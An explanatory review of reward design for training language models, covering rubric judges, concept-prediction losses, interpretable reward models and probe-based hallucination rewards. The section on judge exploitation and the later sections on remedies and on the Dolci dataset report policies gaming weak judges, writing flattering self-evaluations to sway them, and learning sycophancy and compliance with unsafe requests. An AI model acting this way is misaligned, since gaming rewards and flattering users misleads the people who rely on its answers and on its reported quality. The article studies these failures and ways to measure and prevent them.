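A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and accurately describes the flaw scores 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it scores 0. A proof with minor errors scores up to 0.62 if the model assesses it honestly and at most 0.50 if the model claims it is perfect. Only a rigorous proof that the model recognizes as rigorous scores 1.

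As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers began to run the verifier many times on each new proof and accepted a low score only if the second check confirmed the faults in enough of the analyses. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The system also used a very large search. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, analyzed each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore don't show how much of the performance came from rewarding rigor in training.

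The written analysis locates the faults, which helps the model revise a proof, but GRPO's updates don't use the locations.

### How much rubrics improve training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Their main baseline used the same judge without a rubric, asking it to score each response from 1 to 10. Rubric training achieved a relative improvement over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

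A smaller experiment helps explain the gains. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copy expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
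| Model-written rubric, using a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain judge by 12 points, but just showing the judge a reference answer gave a gain of 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from expert knowledge, and the rubric adds a smaller gain by splitting that knowledge into questions the judge can answer one at a time.

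The details of the rubric mattered less than expected. In another comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered this to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model struggles to write useful pitfalls because it has to anticipate the policy's mistakes.

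GPT-4o mini judged the responses in training and in the HealthBench test, so the test score could rise if the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The multiple-choice results are less exposed to this problem.

### What the judge wrongly accepts

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the more capable GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the same responses against the same rubrics, but their verdicts were not used in training.

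Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and calculated how much of this new credit was wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference models reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the judge newly accepts criteria worth 5, 3 and 2, and all three reference models reject the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the estimate conservative.

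| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o mini's ordinary error rate gave little indication of this. On the untrained policy's medical answers, it agreed with the majority of the reference models on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly accepted 10.3%. Training then rewarded responses that triggered those errors, until the errors accounted for most of the new credit. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

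The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria and had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake, then grouped the explanations. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** A criterion asks for a drug and a dose, and the judge accepts a response that gives only the drug.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the response never makes, or accepts a claim without the reason that the criterion requires.
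- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or any mention of the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same, so a better judge reduces the number of mistakes without much changing which types occur.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare the original model's answers to those of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The reference models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it.

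They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it might mislead or ramble. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

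This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain with better-balanced rubrics. Each configuration also had only one training run. Language models gave the rubric-free verdicts, and they may favor shorter responses more than a patient would, but that preference would less easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

HealthBench can also have the same blind spot as the rubrics used in training, because about 76% of its weight goes to criteria that reward including something. The policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training, even though the reference models preferred the original model when they judged without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains may have the same problem.

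### Program checks and other remedies

One remedy is to leave less to the judge by having programs check criteria where possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. If a criterion says that the response must give the time on a clock, a language model extracts the time stated in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model is given neither the correct time, which it might copy, nor the image, from which it might work out the time itself. About 61% of the criteria in the data for training this model could be checked this way. A judge, also without access to the image, checks the rest.

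Yu and colleagues also set a response's reward to zero if it fails an essential criterion, so that minor points can't make up for major failures. The drug answer that earned 0.7 would earn zero if stating the dose were essential.

They compared their method with ordinary answer checks on three training sets, using Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 15 benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 73.5.

| Training set | Answer checks | Rubrics with program checks |
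|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points reflect the whole method, including the rubrics and the rule for essential criteria. A separate audit measures the effect of the program checks alone. The reward model wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of responses designed to fool it with program checks and 21.2% without them. For responses that never stated a final answer, the rates were 11.5% with the checks and 15.1% without. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed. Letting the extracting model see the correct values raised the error rate on deceptive responses to 22.4%, which supports hiding those values from it.

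The reductions are modest, and nearly a fifth of the deceptive responses still passed. The method also depends on criteria that name a specific value, so a criterion about tact or clarity still needs a judge or a reward read from a model's internal activity.

Another remedy is to stop training before exploitation takes over. To decide when to stop, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They add the rubric to the prompt, let the policy write responses, and then measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gap was smallest partway through training, within 100 updates of the peak in the reference models' scores. The judge's own reward kept rising until at or near the end of training, so it would not have shown when to stop.

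Neither remedy supplies a missing criterion. Adding more negative criteria may not be enough, since the pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics made no difference to the score. The new criteria probably have to come from mistakes the policy actually makes. Mahmoud and colleagues cite two attempts at this. In one, He and colleagues noticed that policies were writing flattering evaluations of their own answers to sway the judge, and added criteria against it. In the other, Rezaei and colleagues updated the rubric during training by comparing pairs of responses, so that it could cover new faults as they appeared.

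## Training a model to predict concepts instead of exact words

Concept prediction replaces or supplements next-token prediction, not training on preferences or rewards. It is meant to reduce the penalty for predicting "mom" where a text says "mother".

Some researchers count any word from a set of interchangeable words as a correct prediction. Others train the model to predict a learned representation of a longer stretch of text.

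### Building sets of words

In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) built sets of related words for the nouns in a text. They took some synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words that doesn't account for context, and got others by giving a language model the sentence and asking for alternatives that fit. They also collected hypernyms, which are broader terms.

Their example synonyms for "cake" are "pie" and "cookie", and their broader terms are "dessert" and "baked goods". But a pie is not a cake, so if a text says that someone baked a cake, giving credit for "pie" teaches the model that a different event is equally likely. "Dessert" would be true, though less informative.

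In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) also covered verbs and adjectives, and took the candidate synonyms from the model itself. At each suitable word, they listed the model's 100 most likely next tokens. They then either kept up to ten whose embeddings were close to the original word's, or had an instruction-tuned version of the model choose the synonyms. The alternatives to "placed" in "this sticker can be placed here" include "positioned", "attached" and "put". Having a model choose works only if the model is good enough. The smallest Falcon model found no synonyms for about two thirds of the words.

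### Averaging or adding the probabilities

The two papers turn a set of words into a loss in different ways. For a set of n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

averaging loss (*Beyond Tokens*) = −(log p₁ + ... + log pₙ) / n

pooling loss (*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*) = −log(p₁ + ... + pₙ)

Suppose the next word in the text is "mother" and the model gives "mother" a probability of 0.6, "mom" 0.1 and "mum" 0.01. The table shows each loss and how strongly it pushes the words' scores, which the network converts into probabilities. A positive number makes the word more likely.

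| | Probability | Next-token loss | Averaging loss | Pooling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | | 0.51 | 2.47 | 0.34 |
| Push on "mother" | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.27 | +0.25 |
| Push on "mom" | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| Push on "mum" | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.32 | +0.004 |

The averaging loss makes "mother" less likely, even though "mother" is the word in the text, and pushes up "mum" most strongly. The loss is lowest when each of the three words has a probability of one third. The model would then write "mum" as often as "mother", even in an American legal document.

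The pooling loss depends only on the three words' total probability, 0.71, so it would be the same if "mom" had 0.6 and "mother" 0.1. It reaches zero when the three probabilities add up to 1. The loss therefore doesn't force the model to use the words equally, but it doesn't encourage variety either. Training most strongly reinforces whichever of the three is already most likely, even if the text uses another one.

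Zhang and colleagues combine the pooling loss with the ordinary one:

loss for a noun, verb or adjective = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × pooling loss

The pooling loss is also set to zero once the set's total probability passes 0.6. It would therefore be zero in the "mother" example, although the total passed 0.6 less than 1% of the time in training.

### The claim of consistent gains in *Beyond Tokens*

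In each run, Iyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts, *New York Times* abstracts or a mixture of these. Half of the concept runs used the averaging loss, and the other half used ordinary next-token training on copies of each sentence, with a different word from the set in each copy. They then fine-tuned every model on seven benchmarks, mostly classification tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech.

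They report that the concept models were consistently better than all the next-token baselines on all seven, but their results contradict this. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, a baseline scored highest, at 87.2% compared with 85.5% for the best concept model. On hate speech, the best baseline and the best concept model tied at 90.5%.

The comparison also favors the concept models because there were more of them. There were 32 concept runs (two ways of training, two levels of concept, two sources of words and four datasets) and only eight baseline runs. If the method made no difference and the runs were interchangeable, a concept run would have the best score on 80% of benchmarks on average, or 5.6 of the seven. The concept runs were ahead on at most five and tied on one, which is about what chance would give.

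Averages are a fairer comparison. On SNLI, the 16 runs with the averaging loss had a mean score of 61%, and five of them did no better than guessing. The baselines had a mean of 83%. On GLUE, another language-understanding benchmark, the averaging loss did better, with a mean of 71% compared with 67% for the baselines. The results may be this erratic because fine-tuning lasted only 100 updates, which is very short.

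The researchers also claim lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. These are the results for models trained and tested on the mixture, using broader terms:

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Next-token baseline | 63.3 |
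| Copies with words suggested by a language model | 55.5 |
| Copies with words from WordNet | 63.9 |
| Averaging loss, words suggested by a language model | 243.7 |
| Averaging loss, words from WordNet | 227.7 |

Every run with the averaging loss had a higher perplexity than its matching baseline. Some increase is expected, since this loss can lower the probability of the word in the text. But only the runs with copied sentences support the claim of lower perplexity. The claim that concept models transfer better to other kinds of text is also doubtful, because the researchers measured transfer with ordinary perplexity for the baselines and a concept-based version for the concept models.

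In one example from Iyer and colleagues, the baseline's top predictions after "This word has appeared in 53" were all forms of "articles", while the concept models spread the probability over "searches", "articles", "episodes" and "cases". They see this as broader conceptual understanding, but appearing in 53 episodes is a different fact from appearing in 53 articles, so the training may be teaching the models to treat words as interchangeable even when they change the facts.

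### Better results from pooling

The evidence for the pooling loss is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained nine Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with three random seeds, on up to 2 million tokens of web text. They compared the loss with ordinary next-token training, with a version that used random words in place of the synonyms, and with training on copied sentences like those in *Beyond Tokens*.

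The concept-trained models matched human judgments of sentence similarity more closely than all the baselines did. They also did better on science and fact questions, but not on commonsense questions.

Overall perplexity was about 1 to 2 points worse than with next-token training, and roughly the same as before any extra training. Perplexity improved on the nouns, verbs and adjectives that the concept loss covered, even though this loss also gives credit to other words. This is probably because the training put more emphasis on the covered words. When the researchers gave these words five times the usual weight in next-token training, perplexity on them improved even more. But the models trained this way agreed less well with human similarity judgments, which suggests that the synonyms helped with that agreement.

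The benefit to sentence representations may not last through contrastive training, which developers usually use when they want a model to compare sentences. This training pulls the representations of related sentences together and pushes others apart. On one of the web datasets, the scores of versions of the same model differed by up to 30 points before this training and by at most 1.2 points afterwards.

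Applying the concept loss to only one word per text raised agreement with human judgments about as much as applying it to every suitable word.

### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

In both papers, each occurrence of a word gets its own set. For *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) built one list of 9,061 concepts for all models. Language models and WordNet proposed synonyms, another language model kept those that fitted the sentence, and software merged overlapping sets. One concept contains "safety", "protection" and "security".

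During training, the software divides each word's predicted probability evenly among the concepts it belongs to, then adds up the shares for each concept. An extra loss compares these totals with a target based on the word in the text and its synonyms. Zheng and Shani show that next-token prediction and both earlier concept losses are special cases of this loss.

The running example is "practice the following sun", which the text continues with "safety". At first, Llama 3.2 1B gave "safety" and "protection" probabilities of about 32% each. Ordinary training changed these to 34% and 39%. Concept training changed them to 26% and 42%, so the model became less likely to write the word in the text and more likely to write a synonym.

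Across nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, concept training raised scores on science questions by 0.5 to 1.9 points over ordinary training. It made no consistent difference on commonsense questions. Overall perplexity was again worse, at 19.3 compared with 17.9 for Llama 3.2 1B.

Sharing credit among synonyms may not explain the gains on science questions. Only about 0.2% of positions had a concept target, but the loss gave each an extra weight roughly 250 to 400 times that of an ordinary token. To test the effect of emphasis alone, Zheng and Shani put the extra weight on the exact word in the text. Benchmark performance was comparable to that with the concept loss, but the synonyms got less probability and overall perplexity was worse.

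### Learned codes for groups of tokens

Word lists can't represent an idea that takes a whole phrase to express. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, let the model learn its own units. Their model, ConceptLM, works as follows:

1. The first layers turn each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents it in context.
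2. The model averages the hidden states of every four tokens and calls the result a concept.
3. It learns a codebook, a limited set of reference vectors that can be combined to approximate these averages.
4. Extra layers predict the next concept as a weighted mixture of the reference vectors.
5. The model adds the predicted concept to the hidden states that it uses to predict the next tokens.

The total loss has three parts:

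loss = next-token loss + error in the predicted concept + error in the codebook's approximation

The codebook limits what the model can predict. Without it, the extra layers could output any list of numbers, including lists that don't represent any real concept.

ConceptLM is better understood as a way to make the model plan a few tokens ahead, because its concepts differ greatly from sets of synonyms. A group of four tokens can end in the middle of a phrase, and nothing in the loss requires "my mother called" and "my mom rang" to have the same code. The next-token loss also still fully penalizes the model for choosing a synonym.

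Liu and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. The largest averaged 45.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for an ordinary model and 43.5% for one with extra layers to match its size. However, ContextLM, an earlier model that also processes groups of tokens but doesn't predict explicit concepts, reached 45.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from the architecture. In a smaller test that kept the architecture fixed, adding the concept and codebook losses raised the average from 39.6% to 40.3%.

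Adding concepts to an existing model helped even less. After further training on 9.6 billion tokens, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with concept layers averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original model trained on the same text.

A team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University later tried the method at a much larger scale. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens in the first stage and on a smaller, more selective dataset in the second. The table compares it with Olmo 3 7B, which was trained on the same data.

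| Benchmark | Olmo, stage 1 | Concept model, stage 1 | Olmo, stage 2 | Concept model, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 46.6 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.3 | 45.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| MATH-500 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| Code average | 25.2 | 27.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 |

The concept model reached Olmo's final stage-1 loss after about half as many tokens, but it is also larger. In a shorter comparison over 200 billion tokens, an ordinary model of the same size had a slightly lower training loss. The concept model needed 85% as much computation, because its extra layers process one concept for every four tokens. It also did better than an ordinary model given the same amount of computation. The evidence therefore supports a gain in efficiency more than a gain in what a model of a given size can learn.

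### Predicting sentences and internal features

Meta's Large Concept Models (2024) represent each sentence as an embedding and predict the embedding of the next one, as Zheng and Shani explain. Two wordings of the same sentence should have similar embeddings, so a different wording should add little to the prediction error. But many different sentences could come next, and the average of their embeddings may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

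Continuous-concept pretraining, or CoCoMix, takes its concepts from features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a language model. The model being trained learns to predict these features and mixes the predictions into its hidden states. Unlike ConceptLM's codes, these features often have meanings that people can describe.

*NITP* (2026) still trains the model to predict single tokens, but adds a loss for predicting a continuous representation of each token's meaning. Under this loss, "mom" could count as nearly right when the text says "mother", although the ordinary next-token loss still penalizes it.

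### Effects on reasoning and alignment

The best evidence for better reasoning is the Shanghai model's higher GSM8K score. But the team's only comparison with an ordinary model of the same size was on training loss, so the extra parameters could explain some or all of the GSM8K gain. MATH-500 scores barely improved after the second stage. The synonym methods improved answers to multiple-choice science questions, which depend heavily on knowledge. None of these experiments tested whether the models' reasoning steps were valid.

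There is even less evidence about alignment in the sense of making a model honest or safe. Zhang and colleagues use "semantic alignment" to mean agreement with people about which sentences are similar. The benchmarks for *Conceptizer* include toxicity, but they test whether a classifier can recognize toxic text from the model's hidden states, not whether the model writes it. Iyer and colleagues did not test whether their models made up information.

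There is little reason to expect concept prediction alone to make a model more truthful, because it still treats the training text as correct. If a text says that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a concept loss also rewards the model for predicting "spot" instead of "see", so the model learns the same false claim in more than one wording.

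## Building rewards from concepts

Unlike concept prediction, reinforcement learning can favor true claims over false ones if the reward depends on whether they are true. Developers can tie a reward to a named concept such as truthfulness in two main ways. They can build a reward model that has to calculate its score from concepts, or they can read the concept from a language model's internal activity.

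### Scoring each concept first

Instead of going straight to a single score, a concept bottleneck reward model first scores the response on several named concepts and then adds up those scores. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum:

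reward = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + ... + w₁₀ × c₁₀

Each c is a concept score and each w is its weight. A separate part of the model sets the weights after reading the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about painkillers than in a request for a poem.

Suppose the weights for the painkiller question are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for safety, 0.1 for readability and zero for the rest. One response scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on these concepts, for a reward of 0.68. Another scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.80. A developer can see from the sum that the second response wins because of its safety score.

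The drawback is the number of labels. For each pair of responses, someone has to say which is more helpful, which is safer and so on, so ten concepts need ten labels. Laguna and colleagues therefore had the software choose which labels to buy. The rule that worked best estimates how much a label would teach the model:

expected information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

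Suppose two versions of the model fit the data so far equally well. One gives a probability of 0.9 that response A is safer than response B, and the other gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but each version alone has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits. The gain from getting a label is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label would favor one version over the other. If both versions give 0.5, the question may be a close call, and the gain is zero because the label would not favor either version.

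On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random selection. Choosing the labels with the most uncertain predictions did not help much. The final preferences were about equally accurate under every rule, so the better concept scores improved only the explanations.

The experiment can't show whether these ten concepts account for human preferences. A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. The researchers then calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the concept labels, so the data had the structure the model assumes.

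The concept scores may also contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, because training adjusts them both to match the concept labels and to predict the preferences. If longer responses usually win, for example, the "correctness" score can partly encode length. Researchers call this leakage, and Laguna and colleagues warn that concept bottlenecks are vulnerable to it.

### Finding the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

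*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model that takes its concepts from patterns a language model has already learned and uses no concept labels.

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because each one helps to represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder translates this list into a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros:

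1. An encoder calculates how strongly each of 65,536 possible features is present.
2. It keeps the 192 strongest features and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original 4,096 numbers from those 192 features.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt numbers and the originals.

Only a few features can be active at once, so training favors features that represent recurring patterns in text. People can often describe these patterns, such as "mathematical calculation" or "medical advice". SARM's autoencoder learned from activations at the last token of each sentence, on the theory that they reflect the meaning of the whole sentence.

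To build the reward model, the researchers cut the language model off halfway through its layers and attached the encoder. The reward is the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by a learned weight. They then trained the remaining layers and these weights on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but kept the encoder fixed.

The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

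| Reward model | Score |
|---|---|
| SARM (4.3 billion parameters) | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |
| Skywork's 8B reward model | 71.8 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 |
| SARM, randomly initialized layer instead of the encoder | 68.4 |

Skywork also supplied SARM's preference data, so its model is a natural comparison. SARM beat it by 1.8 points with fewer parameters, which suggests that scoring through features doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate. Two smaller versions of SARM scored much lower, at 62.5 and 64.2.

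### Whether the names explain the score

SARM's reward is exactly the sum of its weighted features, but the names of those features are guesses. GPT-4o wrote them after training, from passages in which each feature was active. One feature with a positive weight is called "ethical considerations". Its sample passages include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy trained on this reward might be rewarded for a polite closing line. Another feature, called "derogatory and offensive", is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.

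The benchmark score is weak evidence that the features are named correctly. SARM lost only 5.2 points when a randomly initialized layer replaced the encoder. The layers below the encoder can apparently adapt to make almost any set of features useful. They can also adapt to the real encoder, so after training a feature may no longer represent exactly what it did when the autoencoder learned it.

Changing a feature's weight is a better test. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety questions rose clearly, while the distribution of all other rewards hardly changed. This shows that the feature affects the score roughly in line with its name. But the other rewards included those for rejected responses to safety questions and for all responses to other questions, so some unsafe responses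 could also have received higher rewards without visibly changing the distribution.

These tests all used existing responses, so they leave open whether a policy in training could exploit the features.

### Rewards read from internal activity

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a model states as fact. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of neural networks.

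Goodfire started from evidence that a language model's internal activity can indicate that a claim is doubtful even when the model can't reliably express that doubt in words. A probe is a small classifier that detects such a concept from the activity. Goodfire's method, RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), uses probes to provide the reward.

The researchers first needed labels to train the probes. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, wrote long factual answers to about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 5 million checkable claims, checked each twice using web search, and found 23% unsupported. The researchers trained one probe to find where each claim begins and ends, and another to estimate whether the claim is false. They then had Gemma respond to the false claims and Gemini grade the results. They trained two more probes to predict these grades, one for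 corrections and one for retractions.

Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. The policy, which starts as a copy of Gemma, answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer. The first two probes read the copy's activity and flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
3. In a separate prompt, the policy decides whether to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim and writes a short passage that does so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
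4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and the matching probe estimates the chance that the attempt resolved the error.
5. The algorithm makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

A correction can earn up to 0.95 and a retraction about 0.62, since retracting is easier to learn. Maintaining the claim earns nothing. The frozen copy also judges in words whether the attempt is readable and specific. An unreadable attempt gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0.

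At inference time, the probes continue to monitor the policy as it writes. When they flag a claim, the policy writes several corrections or retractions, the reward probes help choose one, and the policy continues its answer from there.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations for the whole system when it chooses from 32 attempts per claim. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, show how the number of false claims per answer falls:

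| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions left in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Subtracting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part comes from leaving the corrections in the text, which leads the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The final 13 points come from the claims that the policy fixed or withdrew, minus the true claims that it wrongly changed.

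Some of this reduction doesn't require training. The original Gemma, monitored with the same probes and with its own corrections left in the text, had 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained policy reached 57% with a single attempt per claim. Training therefore added about 26 points, and choosing from 32 attempts added about one more. Without the corrections in the text, the trained system had 31% fewer hallucinations.

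Other ways of training did worse. Fine-tuning Gemma to copy the corrections and retractions in the probes' training data gave a 39% reduction in a single run. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's own written ratings as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more.

A test without any training also supports the use of probes. The original Gemma wrote 256 attempts for each flagged claim, and either the probes or Gemma's written ratings helped select one. With the probes, the selected attempt properly resolved about 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% with the ratings. Gemma's internal activity evidently contains information about the quality of a correction that is missing from its ratings.

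With corrections left in the text, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false (precision), but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims (recall). Of the false claims they caught, the policy corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%.

When the probes flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it about 29% to 44% of the time. The trained policy almost never did, because its reward gives nothing for keeping a claim, and it lost nearly one true claim per answer as a result. The policy did not become overly cautious in other respects. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without corrections in the text, compared with 63.6 for the original. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

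Corrections also derailed the answer about 3% of the time. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy corrected a false statement about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### Costs and limits of RLFR

Calculating the probe rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that having Gemini check the same attempts with web search would have cost $344,064, 90 times as much. The estimate counts one search for each of about 9.8 million attempts, at $35 per thousand searches.

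The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions for the reward probes. At the same price per search, that would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving from 90 times to about 13 times. But the labels are a one-time cost, and a developer could use the probes in several training runs. Training with Gemini's more accurate rewards might also take fewer attempts to reach the same result.

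A more serious limit is that Gemini both supplied the labels and evaluated the policy. If Gemini wrongly accepts certain corrections, the probes can learn that mistake, the policy can exploit it, and the evaluation will count the bad corrections as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, but the 58% still depends mainly on Gemini's judgment. The result also comes from a single 12-billion-parameter model on one kind of task.

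### Finding unwanted concepts before training

RLFR starts with a concept the developer already wants to reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, including most of the RLFR researchers, look for concepts that a preference dataset would reward by accident. Earlier studies also searched preference data for concepts, but Bhalla and colleagues trained models to test whether they learned the predicted concepts.

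The researchers studied Dolci, an open dataset used to train Olmo 3, with about 260,000 usable preference pairs. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the responses and grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. They also grouped the preference pairs by the content of both responses, without regard to which one was chosen. For each group of pairs and each cluster of features, they calculated:

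difference = (chosen − rejected) in this group − (chosen − rejected) in all other pairs

Here "chosen" and "rejected" are how often the features appear in each kind of response. Suppose that in pairs about dangerous requests, features for giving instructions appear in 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. In all other pairs, the figures are 50% and 45%. The first gap exceeds the second by 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points, so the data specifically favors instructions in response to dangerous requests. Subtracting the gap in other pairs matters because chosen responses may be longer and so contain more of many features.

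After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO, this method's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which looked for effects on particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had less influence on the model. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, which probably made prediction easier than it would be on new prompts.

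The search found that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and models trained on it became less resistant to those requests. It also rewards responses that flatter users who have speculative ideas about physics, and responses that link to sensitive resources, though the links were almost always invented.

### Removing a concept from the reward

Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, the reward can subtract it:

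new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

Suppose a heavily formatted response has a reward of 2.0 and a formatting score of 1.5, while a plain one has a reward of 1.6 and a formatting score of 0.1. Subtracting λ times the formatting score, with λ at 0.5, gives new rewards of 1.25 and 1.55, so the plain response now has the higher reward. Adding the score instead encourages the concept. The concept score can come from a probe or an autoencoder feature. With DPO, the correction goes into the loss.

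Bhalla and colleagues compared this reward shaping with other remedies, such as removing examples or tokens from the data. The results depended on how well they could separate the unwanted concept from others:

- **Planted traits.** They altered 5% of the training examples to teach traits such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. Reward shaping substantially reduced these traits.
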